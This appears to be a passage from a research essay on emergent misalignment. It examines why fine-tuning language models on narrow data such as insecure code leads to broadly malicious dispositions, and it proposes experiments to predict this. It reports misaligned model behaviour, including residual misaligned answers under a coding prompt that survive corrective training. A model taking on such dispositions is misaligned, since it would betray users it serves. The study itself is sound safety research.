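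Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. This fits the probit line, since longer training moves a model up the line. The loss-complexity formula describes a different effect, in which a network leaves one solution for another after enough training. The formula gives no reason to expect such a switch on insecure code alone, because the narrow and broad dispositions fit the data about equally well. A better test would train on a mixture for much longer and check whether the conditional harm fades. Dubiński and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations. Afterwards, only 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, but this was still ten times the rate without the prompt.

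Complexity is the hardest variable to assess. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but no schedule made the model behave much better at a similar or lower training loss. In the sorting task, by contrast, small changes to the starting weights were enough to switch the network from one solution to the other.

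This evidence supports a bias towards the broad disposition but doesn't show that the bias is towards simplicity. In Evans's argument, a broadly malicious character is simpler mainly in the sense that it is more probable given the pretraining text. As Carlsmith pointed out, simplicity in that sense predicts nothing. The argument would become testable if researchers measured the probability that the pretrained model assigns to each character and used it to predict the result of fine-tuning.

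The toy accounts of selection and the persona account both include a prior and evidence that can outweigh it, but the toy tasks lack a prior that comes from text about people. A network trained from random weights to copy tokens has no information about which traits tend to occur together, so nothing in it connects bird names with the nineteenth century or sabotaged code with cruelty. The effect of a request depends on the same kind of knowledge, because the model has to represent the difference between obeying an instruction and betraying a user.

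Toy tasks could include such a prior. Researchers could invent a population of characters with known correlations between their traits, train a small network to predict what each character writes, and then fine-tune it on one trait. If the other traits changed in proportion to their correlation with the first, researchers would have a selection rule that predicts dispositions before fine-tuning begins. To test the rule on a language model, they would estimate the correlations between traits in its pretraining text and check whether these predict the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues had to measure.
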